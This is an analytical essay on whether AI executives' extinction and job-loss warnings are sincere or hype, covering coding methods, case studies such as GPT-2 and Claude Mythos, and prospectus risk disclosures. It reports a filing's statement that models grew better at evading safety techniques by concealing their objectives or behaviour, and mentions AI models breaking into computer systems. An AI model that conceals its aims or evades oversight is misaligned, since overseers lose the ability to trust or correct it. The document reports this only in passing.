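Suppose two coders read 200 statements, each marks 60 of them as extinction warnings, and they agree on 170. Observed agreement is 170 ÷ 200 = 0.85. If each had marked 30 percent of the statements at random, both would have marked 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 of them and neither would have marked 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so chance agreement is 0.09 + 0.49 = 0.58. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) = 0.27 ÷ 0.42, or about 0.64. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

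The same figures imply that the coders agreed on 45 extinction warnings and on 125 statements that weren't extinction warnings, and that each marked 15 warnings the other didn't. Each coder would report 60 warnings, but a quarter of them would be disputed. If the disputed statements happened to fall just before funding rounds, a finding about timing would depend on whose labels the researcher used.

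A kappa of 0.64 is still respectable for this kind of material. When Saeri and colleagues had people judge whether a passage acknowledged any AI risk, kappa ranged from 0.43 to 0.72 between pairs of human coders, and from 0.64 to 0.88 between a language model and the humans.

Researchers can now use language models to code thousands of statements cheaply. Nakamura and colleagues repeated coding tasks from 14 political science studies with 13 models and three human coders, and found that recent models agreed with the humans about as often as the humans agreed with one another. The models also disagreed most about the texts that divided the humans, and a clearer codebook reduced both kinds of disagreement.

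Even with good agreement, the conclusions can be wrong. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) tested hypotheses with no real effect and reports that researchers could produce a false positive for 94 percent of them just by choosing among models and prompts. Even the best models it tested had about a one-in-three risk of producing a wrong conclusion, and the risk was no lower on tasks where human coders agreed well. Newer models may do better, but a critic of AI companies, or a company's own researcher, could still try several models and publish the most convenient result. Announcing the model and the prompt in advance would prevent that.

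Rare categories need extra care when a language model classifies text. Jaworski and Sutton's *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) used a language model to classify passages about AI in 9,821 annual reports of British companies. In a test set of 474 passages that a person had also labelled, the model flagged 40 as describing harm that AI had already caused, and all 40 were false alarms. Extinction warnings are also rare in most corporate writing, so a person should check every one that a model flags.

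The last step is to divide the count of warnings by the total number of statements or words. Jaworski and Sutton found 28 reports that mentioned AI risk in 2020 and 643 in 2025, a 23-fold increase. But they had also processed more reports for 2025, and the share that mentioned AI risk rose about 15-fold, from 2.8 to 41.2 percent. Counts of executives' warnings need the same correction, since a chief executive who becomes famous speaks more often about everything. Dividing by the number of statements shows how often someone raises a danger, and dividing by the number of words shows how much of what they say is about it. If an executive publishes nine short posts about products and one very long essay about extinction, only 10 percent of their statements are warnings, but the essay may contain most of their words.

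### Two studies that count

*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) contains the longest count of an AI company's vocabulary. The researchers collected 424 articles from OpenAI's website and 30 of its research publications, dated between December 2015 and July 2025. In the web articles, "safe" and related words appeared 64 times in 2022, 384 times in 2023 and 687 times in 2024. The researchers call this a five-fold spike, but the 2023 count was six times the 2022 count, and the 2024 count was nearly eleven times as high.

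These raw counts are not adjusted for how much OpenAI published each year. Mentions of most other words in the researchers' table also rose, as one would expect if the company was simply publishing more text. "Policy" went from 20 mentions in 2022 to 122 in 2024, and "responsible" from 5 to 28. Safety words made up 33 percent of mentions of the table's nine words in 2022 and 51 percent in 2024. The nine words are a poor substitute for a total word count, because the researchers chose them for their connection to ethics. But on this rough measure, the emphasis on safety grew by about half, far less than the eleven-fold rise in raw mentions.

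The words also changed meaning. "Policy" appeared 143 times in 2017 because in reinforcement learning, which trains AI through rewards, a policy is the rule by which an AI agent chooses its actions. In 2019 "safety" often referred to Safety Gym, OpenAI's software for testing how safely AI agents learn, but by 2023 and 2024 it appeared in phrases about risk and about the company's safety and security committee. An announcement of a new safety committee is more reassurance than warning, so a rising count of "safety" may not mean that OpenAI was warning more about risk, and the table has no row for extinction.

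The count is close to worthless as evidence about motive. The jump followed the release of ChatGPT, which gave OpenAI a product to advertise, but also millions of users to protect and many more officials to answer, so it would have written more about safety in 2023 whether it was sincere or cynical. Wilfley and colleagues nevertheless conclude that OpenAI engaged in "ethics washing," which means using ethical language to protect a company's reputation. They point out that only 16 of the 424 articles contained any form of the word "ethics," and argue that talk of safety had displaced concerns about justice. That may be a fair complaint about OpenAI's priorities, but a company trying to protect its reputation with ethical language would presumably have used the word more often.

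Pérez-Urbina (2025) coded individual sentences in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, which makes it possible to tell a warning from a reassurance. The study covers 14 essays, opinion pieces, speeches and book chapters by seven AI executives and investors, including Altman, Amodei and Pichai. The "doctrine" is an excessive trust in technology's power to solve social problems. Each sentence that expresses or reinforces it adds one or two points to a text's score, and each sentence that opposes it subtracts one or two. Pérez-Urbina then divides the total by the text's length. For example, a 2,000-word essay with six two-point sentences that call technology the engine of progress and four one-point sentences that put efficiency first gets 16 points, or 8 per 1,000 words.

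Most of the texts leaned towards the doctrine, and five of the seven authors scored higher in their later text than in their earlier one. A better, even utopian, future was among the most common themes. In 13 of the 14 texts, the authors acknowledged risks but then played them down, justified them or proposed a remedy, often a technical one. The investor Marc Andreessen acknowledged no risks in the remaining text, a manifesto.

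This result is some evidence against the advertising version of the hype hypothesis. When these men write at length for the public, they mostly promise benefits, so if danger is a sales pitch, it is a secondary one. A defender of the hypothesis could reply that sellers have long named a danger and then offered the remedy, as burglar alarm companies do. But an engineer who honestly believes she has found a fix will also describe the problem before the solution.

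Pérez-Urbina's scoring produces part of the pattern. Acknowledging a risk subtracts one point and proposing a technical solution adds two, so an author who names a danger and then describes a technical safeguard scores closer to the doctrine than an author who mentions neither. The study reports no second coder, so there is no measure of agreement, such as kappa, to show whether someone else would have labelled the sentences the same way. The evidence of change over time is also weak, because the study uses only two texts per author, and Altman's appeared just two months apart in 2024.

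Pérez-Urbina says that the scores don't measure anyone's beliefs, and that an author may write differently for different audiences. The paper is less careful with the pause letter of March 2023. Only one of 19 leading executives and investors signed it, and the paper takes this as evidence that the other 18 had moved away from the concern for safety. But several of those 18, including Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Microsoft's Kevin Scott, signed the extinction statement two months later.

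### When the framework supplies the motive

Other researchers interpret what companies write without counting it. They can notice things a count would miss, such as a document that is detailed about future precautions but vague about who pays for an accident. But their conclusions may already be built into the theory they use to interpret the texts.

*What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) covers 75 documents from the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The researchers searched each site for seven words, including "harm," "trust" and "accountability," and kept the relevant pages among the first 25 results. Two of the researchers refined a codebook on small batches of documents, and one then coded the whole set. They found that the companies spread responsibility for safety among themselves, their users and governments, but said little about who would answer for actual harm. The companies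 also asked for regulation but wanted it to be narrow. Anthropic wanted rules to be "as surgical as possible," and Google advised governments to be cautious about changing liability law.

The documents discuss bias and misinformation alongside bioweapons and AI that deceives its makers, which counts against the claim that companies warn about future risks to distract from present harms. Google's advice on liability fits that claim better, because lawsuits are one of the main ways people already harmed by AI can get compensation. But companies in most industries dislike liability, whether or not they warn about extinction.

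De and colleagues go further and treat the documents as strategies for consolidating corporate power. They say from the start that they approach safety talk as "artifacts of power." But if asking for regulation is read as shaping the rules, resisting it as escaping oversight, and admitting uncertainty as making excuses in advance, it is hard to imagine a safety page that would count in a company's favor. They describe their readings as interpretive and not generalizable.

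The same problem is more severe in Bareis's account of how ChatGPT became a sensation. Bareis read the websites of six chatbots, public statements by 17 prominent figures and 86 *New York Times* articles published between November 2022 and August 2024. Bareis identifies four building blocks of the hype, one of which is talk of an apocalypse or a quasi-religious calling. Bareis defines hype as exaggerated and implausible, and the "hypers" who drive it as opportunists who exploit uncertainty about the future and don't care whether what they say is true. These definitions rule out both sincere warnings and true ones before the analysis begins. The 17 figures include Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another neural-network pioneer, neither of whom has a chatbot to sell. A study designed to test motives would compare them with Altman instead of putting them in the same group.

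Bareis's one piece of evidence from behaviour is that no company paused its work after the pause letter. That is a reasonable point against any executive who signed the letter and carried on, but it doesn't show what the others believed.

*The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), a close reading of essays by Altman and Amodei, is an extreme case. Amodei complains about AI leaders who talk like prophets. The paper calls this a "self-exemption move" and argues that his apparent self-awareness "deepens his investment" in the prophetic style. Altman gives the risks two sentences, and the paper takes his brevity as further proof, since a prophet "does not linger on doubt." Neither a long disclaimer nor a short one is evidence for the theory if both would confirm it.

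By contrast, *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast, explicitly makes no claims about why the speakers argue as they do, and notes that the reasons people express may differ from their private ones. A text by itself can show little more than the reasons people express, so a researcher studying motive has to compare it with something outside it, such as the date, the audience or what the speaker stood to lose. Hiding the speaker's name and the date from the coders would also help, because a coder who suspects Altman might otherwise overcount his warnings in the weeks before a share sale.

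### Statements that never reach the count

Most people learn what AI executives say from the news, and journalists prefer alarming remarks to dull ones. Suppose an executive makes 100 public statements about AI in a year, and 10 of them warn of extinction. Newspapers quote 5 of those 10 and 10 of the other 90. A researcher working from press clippings would estimate that a third of the executive's statements warn of extinction, when the true share is a tenth.

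Bareis has little sympathy for the executives but provides some evidence of this bias. The *New York Times* used the image of a battle between technology giants more than their chief executives did, and Pichai told the paper that he sometimes worried when people used the word "race." Bareis also found that headlines took remarks from interviews out of context.

Selective quotation can also distort timing. Reporters write more about a company when it launches a product or prepares to sell shares. An executive who gave the same warning every month would appear in the press most often around those events, and a critic relying on press coverage would find the pattern that the advertising version predicts. Complete transcripts and the executive's own posts are much better sources.

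Some warnings are also replies to interviewers who ask about doom. An executive who answers a direct question with "yes, it could go very badly" has not chosen to raise the subject, and might have looked evasive by refusing to answer. A codebook should record whether the speaker volunteered the warning, because volunteered warnings are much better evidence of a deliberate campaign.

Collections of company statements can miss those that were deleted or never made public. Wilfley and colleagues describe their collection as a snapshot of what OpenAI chose to publish. Using archived copies of the website, they found that the company had changed the labels on some pages. For example, it had moved a 2023 article called "Planning for AGI and beyond" from "Safety & Alignment" to "Safety." If a company quietly removed its most frightening posts before a share sale, it would look calmer in a later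 collection than it had been, so researchers should save pages as they appear.

The rules for choosing texts exclude still more. Three of the four main studies leave out the 2023 extinction statement, the best-known piece of risk rhetoric. Wilfley et al. and De et al. included only texts published by the companies, and the statement appeared on the Center for AI Safety's website. Pérez-Urbina required at least 750 words, and the statement is one sentence long. The same rules would exclude Hubinger's post about the odds of extinction. Pérez-Urbina's rules also left out Musk and Hassabis altogether, because neither had published anything that qualified.

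Private statements are the most serious gap, because they could best reveal whether executives believe what they say in public. An internal message from a chief executive calling the extinction talk good marketing would be stronger evidence for the hype hypothesis than any count of public warnings. A message urging the board to slow down would be strong evidence against the hypothesis.

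## Statements around fundraising and product launches

Most researchers can't see executives' private messages, but they can check the dates of public statements. Critics often point out that a warning came just before a funding round or a product launch. Testing whether this happens more often than chance would predict requires comparing how often warnings come before these events with how often they come at other times.

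The researcher lists every funding round and launch before reading any statements. They then mark a window around each date, say two weeks on either side, and calculate what share of the company's statements are warnings inside and outside the windows. The share could be higher inside because some other event alarmed the whole industry in the same weeks, so the researcher repeats the calculation over the same dates for rivals that weren't raising money. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

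In a hypothetical example, warnings make up 12 percent of a company's statements in ordinary weeks and 18 percent while it is raising money, an increase of six percentage points. Over the same weeks, warnings at rivals that aren't raising money rise five points, from 11 to 16 percent. If the company would otherwise have followed the same trend as its rivals, fundraising explains only one point of its six-point increase.

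Even that point could be noise. If each of the four percentages came from 200 statements, the margin of error would be almost ten points either way. Narrowing it to two points would take about 4,700 statements for each percentage, and more in practice, because executives who give five interviews in a week tend to repeat themselves.

The method can also understate a real effect. If an executive warns before a funding round and rivals reply the next day with their own warnings, the rivals' share rises too, and subtracting it removes part of the effect.

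Neither of the studies that counted or scored AI companies' language compared the weeks around a funding round with other weeks. Their data don't allow it, because Wilfley and colleagues grouped OpenAI's words by year and Pérez-Urbina had only two texts per author.

### Few quiet weeks

If a company is always raising money or launching something, it makes few statements at other times to compare with those made around these events. Between April and June 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, announced a funding round and launched Claude Opus 4.8 on May 28 (Chowdhry, 2026, *Anthropic*), filed confidential paperwork for its share sale on June 1, and released Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, on June 9. Windows of two weeks on either side of those four dates cover 62 of the quarter's 91 days, and windows of four weeks on either side cover the whole quarter.

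This quarter was typical. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic raises $65B in Series H funding, valuing the AI giant at $965B* describes the May round as the latest in a series that had raised the company's valuation from $61.5 billion in March 2025.

Rivals that aren't raising money are just as rare. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, published the day after the filing, mentions that OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's xAI, were also preparing to go public, and that Google planned to raise $80 billion for AI.

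The date of a funding announcement can also mislead, because investors commit their money earlier. Of the $65 billion that Anthropic announced on May 28, $15 billion came from investments that large cloud companies had already promised, so warnings issued that month could not have helped raise that $15 billion.

Individual cases can't measure an effect under these conditions, but they can show which explanations are in trouble.

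| Case | Warning | Money | Launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019: OpenAI withholds the full model | July 2019: Microsoft invests $1 billion | February to November 2019: OpenAI releases four sizes of the model in turn |
| Claude Mythos | April 7, 2026: Anthropic restricts the model | May 28: $65 billion round; June 1: confidential filing | May 28: Claude Opus 4.8; June 9: Mythos 5 and a public version |
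| Job losses | January 2026: Amodei is at his starkest; May: he and Altman sound calmer; June: Amodei warns again | February and May: Anthropic's funding rounds; June 1: its filing | As for Claude Mythos |
| Extinction | September 2026: Coxon resigns and Amodei calls for a slowdown | November: Anthropic goes public | September 1: Claude Fable 5.1 |

### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes a model that could write coherent paragraphs, which the company declined to release in full because of "concerns about malicious applications." It released a much smaller version instead, followed by larger ones in May, August and November. OpenAI's report on the decision, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), explains that the gaps between releases gave researchers time to analyse risks and benefits as the models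 grew. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reports that some AI researchers considered the decision a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt.

The order of events fits the advertising version of the hype hypothesis. The GPT-2 announcement made OpenAI widely known. A month later OpenAI set up a company that could take outside investment, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. But the announcement also reported state-of-the-art results on many language benchmarks, which could have impressed an investor who didn't believe the warnings at all. The delayed release is only weak evidence of sincerity, because OpenAI wasn't selling GPT-2 and lost little by waiting.

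OpenAI's next statements are harder to explain as advertising. In its six-month follow-up, it disclosed that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. A company promoting its model as uniquely powerful would have little reason to publicise this. When it released the full version in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far."

The other versions fit this case poorly. OpenAI was promoting a voluntary publishing practice, which imposed no fixed costs on small rivals. Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington adopted it. The warning also concerned fake news and spam from a model that already existed, so it can't have drawn attention from present harms to distant ones.

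The feared misuse of GPT-2 didn't materialise in 2019. OpenAI based its finding on the smaller versions, since it had only just released the largest, and acknowledged that it couldn't know of every threat. The model could fool readers, though few people seem to have used it for deception. Researchers at Cornell found that 72 percent of one group of readers judged its articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had picked out the samples. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as models wrote more reliably, so the result for GPT-2 is weak evidence about its successors.

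### The restricted release of Claude Mythos

Seven years later, Altman accused Anthropic, a competitor, of "fear-based marketing" over its announcement of *Project Glasswing* (2026). *Project Glasswing* reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic warned that the consequences could be severe if such skills spread to careless or hostile users, and it gave the model to only about 50 organisations.

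Those organisations included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, customers any software company would want. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in free usage. After that, they would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Those prices are two and a half times what *How to Use Claude Mythos*, an unofficial guide from mythos.one, lists for Claude Fable 5.1, September's public model. The difference may be because Mythos Preview costs more to run. Still, the restricted release was partly a launch to the biggest customers, with worldwide publicity, seven weeks before a funding round.

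The free usage was also worth less than a day of Anthropic's revenue, which by May was running at $47 billion a year, or about $129 million a day. Anthropic gave up more by keeping its best model off general sale for nine weeks.

On May 22, six days before the funding round, Anthropic announced that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move" and complained that journalists had repeated the company's claims uncritically.

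When Anthropic (2026) announced its funding round, it wrote about revenue, customer demand and the need for more computing power. It didn't mention danger, and it mentioned safety research only as one use for the money. Companies don't publish everything they tell investors, so the announcement doesn't rule out that warnings about AI risk served as advertising, but rapidly growing sales are enough to explain most of the investors' interest.

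The end of the restriction gives sceptics a stronger argument. In the May 22 update, Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to release such models safely. Eighteen days later, and eight days after filing for its share sale, it released one. According to mythos.one, the public version, Fable 5, passes high-risk requests to an older model, which is a real precaution. Anthropic had also said in May that it hoped to release such models in the near future, so the safeguards may have been nearly ready. But a company seeking publicity from a warning and then revenue from a launch would have followed much the same schedule.

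The regulatory version has some support too. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei presented Mythos Preview as proof that AI now had national strategic importance, and asked for binding rules modelled on aviation safety. Yet the mandatory tests he proposed would apply only to models above a threshold of computing power, which would spare many small developers. The episode does not support the distraction version, because existing software already faced the danger.

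Outside tests support much of what Anthropic claimed about the model. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, and no earlier model had completed it. The network had no active defenders, so AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected one. In AISI's later tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3.

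*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, distinguishes finding a flaw from exploiting it in a working attack, two skills that the publicity conflated. Epoch combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploitation, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent range of 3 to 13 months.

The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Twenty-one notable organisations recorded 262 percent more serious flaws in May than their 2025 average, but spending on the search had also jumped, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. The maintainers of curl, which is heavily audited software, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. Schneier went further than Epoch and denied that the model was better than others at finding flaws.

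He also thought there was "something fishy" about Anthropic's data, because programmers had fixed so few of the reported flaws. By May 22, maintainers of open-source software had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had disclosed to them. Anthropic had already said in the same update that maintainers were overloaded and that most of the usual 90-day repair period remained. Reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, checked 1,752 possible flaws that the model had rated as serious, and confirmed 91 percent as genuine and 62 percent as serious.

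Nobody can observe what an unrestricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April would have done. The developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, backed the restriction the day it was announced. Sceptics pointed out that OpenAI had released GPT-5.5, which scored about as well on several tests, and no catastrophe followed. Epoch replied that some of those tests used an early version of Mythos Preview, and that others were too easy to show how far ahead the April version was. It concluded that the model's abilities weren't just hype. The restriction could have been marketing even if the model was dangerous, but the evidence of danger is stronger than the case that it was marketing.

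### Softer words about jobs

In May 2025 Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. Such warnings should fit the advertising version better than warnings of extinction do, because employers would want a product that does their staff's work but not one that might kill everyone. In *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’*, Angelo (2026) suggests that predictions like these may help justify AI companies' valuations.

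By spring 2026 OpenAI wanted the industry to talk about AI more positively. A year earlier, Chris Lehane, its chief of global affairs, had wanted companies to be "straight up" about which workers might lose their jobs, according to Gizmodo's *The CEOs are No Longer (Publicly) Threatening to Replace Humans With AI*. In April 2026 he told the *San Francisco Standard* that some of the public conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and had consequences. He wanted the industry to explain why AI would be good for people and their families. A man had allegedly thrown a petrol bomb at the gate of Altman's home the week before, and an NBC News poll had found that only 26 percent of American voters viewed AI positively.

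Amodei changed his emphasis on May 5, at a financial services briefing where he shared the stage with Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase. He argued that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, people will do the remaining 10 percent and become about ten times as productive. Three weeks later, Altman told the head of Commonwealth Bank of Australia that he was "delighted to be wrong" about entry-level office jobs, because fewer had disappeared than he had expected. Rogelberg (2026), in *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs apocalypse prophecies*, noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing share sales.

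This is close to the opposite of what the advertising version predicts, which is that warnings would grow stronger as the sales approached, especially in front of bankers, who are both investors and corporate buyers. But the change fits the broader hype hypothesis, that companies drop their warnings once these no longer help their business. In a *Wall Street Journal* article summarised by 凤凰网科技's *美国科技巨头态度突变* (2026), the economist David Autor offered that explanation and a more innocent one. He said executives may have noticed that the labour market hadn't collapsed, and may also have realised that telling people your great new product will wreck the economy is bad business.

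Headlines exaggerated the reversal. In the June 2025 interview that Altman was supposedly retracting, he had said that many jobs would disappear but that people had always found new things to do. In May 2026 he added that the danger might still arrive. Amodei qualified his new argument almost at once. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* that Amodei also said AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and could cause great disruption. His reassuring argument fails under those conditions. A careful coder would mark the speech as both a reassurance and a warning.

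Amodei's statements over the year show no consistent relationship to Anthropic's fundraising. In late January 2026 he repeated his forecast about entry-level jobs and published a long essay on AI's risks. Kahn (2026), in *At Davos, CEOs said AI isn’t coming for jobs as fast as...*, found its language slightly starker than before. Anthropic raised money in February, and again in May, when Amodei sounded calmer. In June, with the share sale pending, he wrote that there was a "decent possibility" of significant and lasting job losses, while denying that he wanted to be a "prophet of doom." A critic can explain the January warnings as advertising and the calmer tone in May as damage control, but needs a third explanation for the June warning.

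The length of the window also matters. Amodei's May 5 remarks came 23 days before the funding round, so a study with two-week windows would count them as ordinary speech, while one with four-week windows would count them as a change of tone before fundraising.

Amodei's colleagues did not keep to a single message either. In the week of the May funding round, Anthropic's co-founder Chris Olah told a conference at the Vatican that AI might displace human labour "at very large scale." Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) emphasised the contrast with Altman. In July the company's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that AI had caused no material rise in American unemployment and that he expected none over the following year. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath*, contrasted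 this with Amodei's forecasts.

Executives at two companies that were not about to go public also softened their statements about jobs, which weakens the case that the share sales caused the change. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI, who had predicted that AI would automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months, later stressed that he had said tasks, not jobs. Andy Jassy of Amazon went from forecasting a smaller workforce to talking about the jobs AI might create. Neither company is a clean comparison, because Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI and Amazon put $5 billion into Anthropic's May round. Chief executives in general are a better control group. In surveys by the consultancy EY-Parthenon, the share who expected AI investment to bring large job cuts fell from about 46 percent in January 2025 to 20 percent in May 2026.

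A shift that wide probably had causes well beyond two share sales. American unemployment was still 4.2 percent in June, and the Yale Budget Lab had found no significant change in the mix of occupations since ChatGPT appeared. An honest forecaster would also have softened their predictions in light of those figures, so Altman's change of mind is little evidence of either hype or sincerity. Fear of violence is a less convincing explanation in his case, because Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* reports that he wrote "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified" in the hours after the attack on his home.

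Lehane's remarks are more revealing because they are direct evidence that a senior OpenAI executive treated the industry's tone as something to manage and thought gloomy talk was doing harm. They count against the theory that OpenAI used warnings as advertising in 2026, but they make it more plausible that commercial and political considerations affect which warnings the company emphasises.

### The warnings of September

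Four months after the calmer talk about jobs, Amodei published an essay calling for AI development to slow down, and Altman agreed. Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5.1 eleven days before the essay, and its share sale was about two months away. A critic who counts any warning within two weeks of a launch as timed to that launch would include this essay, although a warning meant to advertise the model would more naturally have come before the launch.

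The hype hypothesis has difficulty here because it must use the same approaching sale to explain both softer statements in May and stronger ones in September. It could explain both if warnings of job losses frighten customers and voters while warnings of extinction impress investors. That could be true, and it could be tested on investors, but it shouldn't count as a successful prediction if it was devised after both events.

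The distraction version also predicts less talk about jobs and more about extinction. Altman's statements roughly fit that pattern, but Amodei's don't. In June he proposed wage insurance, tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs and, if necessary, a universal basic income, paid for by taxes on AI companies or on capital gains. The framework Anthropic published with the essay planned for outcomes as severe as "unprecedented unemployment." Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at the time, and a company trying to draw attention away from jobs would not have raised the subject again then.

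Coxon's resignation explains the timing of Amodei's essay more simply than the launch or the sale does. The summer's incidents, in which AI models broke into real computer systems, had also given everyone new reasons for alarm. The essay may still have served a commercial interest through regulation, since a slowdown agreed by the leading labs could protect their lead. But a company that slowed down alone would delay the products that its new shareholders were being asked to pay for.

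Hassabis and Musk, who run other labs, offer a rough comparison because both backed the general direction of Amodei's proposal and neither had an IPO ahead of him. Hassabis works for Google, which has been public since 2004, and Musk's SpaceX had already held its share sale by the time he spoke. But both were responding to a debate that Amodei had helped to start, so it's unclear what they would have said without him.

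## What companies tell investors under legal liability

Exaggerating in an essay may embarrass an executive, but a company that misstates something important in a share prospectus may have to compensate the people who bought its shares. In September 2026 an article on the website The State of AI argued that existential risk had for five years been "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss," and that the company would soon have to describe it in a document that its officers and directors sign.

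A prospectus is useful to compare with essays and interviews because the law discourages false statements in it. But the law also encourages companies to list many dangers, so a warning in a prospectus is much weaker evidence that the company believes it than it seems.

### Why lawyers list everything

Before a company sells shares to the American public, it files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), usually on Form S-1. Most of it is the prospectus. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the statement gets a material fact wrong or misleads them by leaving one out. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. The company is liable even for an innocent mistake, but its directors and the banks that sell the shares can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care. Another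 section of the act covers the roadshow, the company's presentation to potential investors.

The law also covers insincere opinions. In a 2015 case about the pharmacy company Omnicare, the Supreme Court ruled that an opinion in a registration statement is untrue if the company doesn't hold it. If Anthropic writes "we believe" in its prospectus, a shareholder can sue on the ground that the company didn't believe what it wrote, but can't bring that claim over a podcast interview.

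Item 105 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rule on risk factors, requires companies to disclose the material factors that make an investment "speculative or risky." The 2020 version discourages generic risks that any company could list, and requires a short summary if the section runs past 15 pages. A danger to the rest of the world belongs in the section only if it could also hurt shareholders, so companies describe even disasters as things that "could adversely affect our business."

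The SEC prefers brief risk disclosures, but lawyers have good reason to write long ones. Shareholders have a claim if a company omits a risk that later comes true, but nobody sues over a listed risk that never materialises. *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (Cazier, McMullin and Treu, 2021) found that courts and SEC staff were less likely to fault longer, more formulaic risk sections.

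Courts can punish companies for presenting a known problem as a hypothetical risk. In 2021 a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit against Alphabet, Google's parent, which had warned that privacy failures might happen when it allegedly already knew of one. So a company whose AI has already misbehaved has to be careful about telling investors that it might.

Accounting researchers have found that risk sections inform investors more than this would suggest. *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings* (Campbell et al., 2014) reported that companies facing greater risk disclosed more of it, and that they devoted more space to the kinds of risk they faced. *Textual Risk Disclosures and Investors' Risk Perceptions* (Kravet and Muslu, 2013) found that share prices became more volatile after companies added to their risk disclosures. *The Benefits of Specific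 Risk-Factor Disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) measured how often companies gave names, dates, places and amounts, and found that the market reacted more strongly to more specific sections.

These studies used annual reports rather than prospectuses for first share sales, and a company that grows riskier will write more about risk and have a more volatile share price, whether or not anyone reads the text. Still, they suggest that the specific passages in a long filing deserve more attention than its total length.

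### Anthropic's 69,800 words

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on October 26. Its risk factors run to 69,800 words, according to the Axios report *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). They fill 93 pages of the filing, which is 335 pages long according to the Associated Press report *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026).

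The length of Anthropic's risk factors section is less remarkable than it sounds. Quantinuum's ran to 50,400 words, though it makes quantum computers, which few people consider a threat to their lives. The risk factors in Meta's prospectus took only 15,600 words, but that document dates from 2012, when the company was called Facebook. Much of Anthropic's section covers ordinary business risks, such as keeping staff and paying for computing power. The company has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to cloud services and equipment, while its customers can cut their spending fairly quickly.

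Anthropic wrote in its SEC filing that "concerns have been raised," both inside the company and by outside researchers, regulators and others, that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without appropriate safeguards. The sentence made headlines, and ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes it in full. It is 61 words long, less than a tenth of one percent of the filing's risk section.

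A lawyer would read this as a statement about concerns. It is true if some people at Anthropic have raised them, and Hubinger had done so publicly the month before. It would be true even if every board member thought Hubinger was wrong. The sentence doesn't commit the company to an opinion that a shareholder could later call insincere, so the *Omnicare* rule barely helps a reader work out what Anthropic's leaders believe.

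Anthropic could hardly have left catastrophic risk out of its prospectus, because Amodei and Hubinger had both warned of it in public. If the share price then fell after a serious accident, an investor's lawyer would have asked why the prospectus omitted a danger that the company's leaders had discussed openly. The disclosure is therefore weak evidence that the leaders are sincere. Suppose a reader expects to find such a warning with 95 percent probability if the leaders sincerely fear extinction and 90 percent if they don't. If the reader initially puts the probability of sincerity at 50 percent, finding the warning raises it to about 51 percent.

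The passages about models that are hard to monitor are more informative. The Fortune report *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes several of them. Anthropic told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives or behaviour, and that its ability to measure how well they follow human intentions "may decline as a result." The models write a large and growing share of the company's code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. A model that misbehaved in this work could damage the systems and the training of later models.

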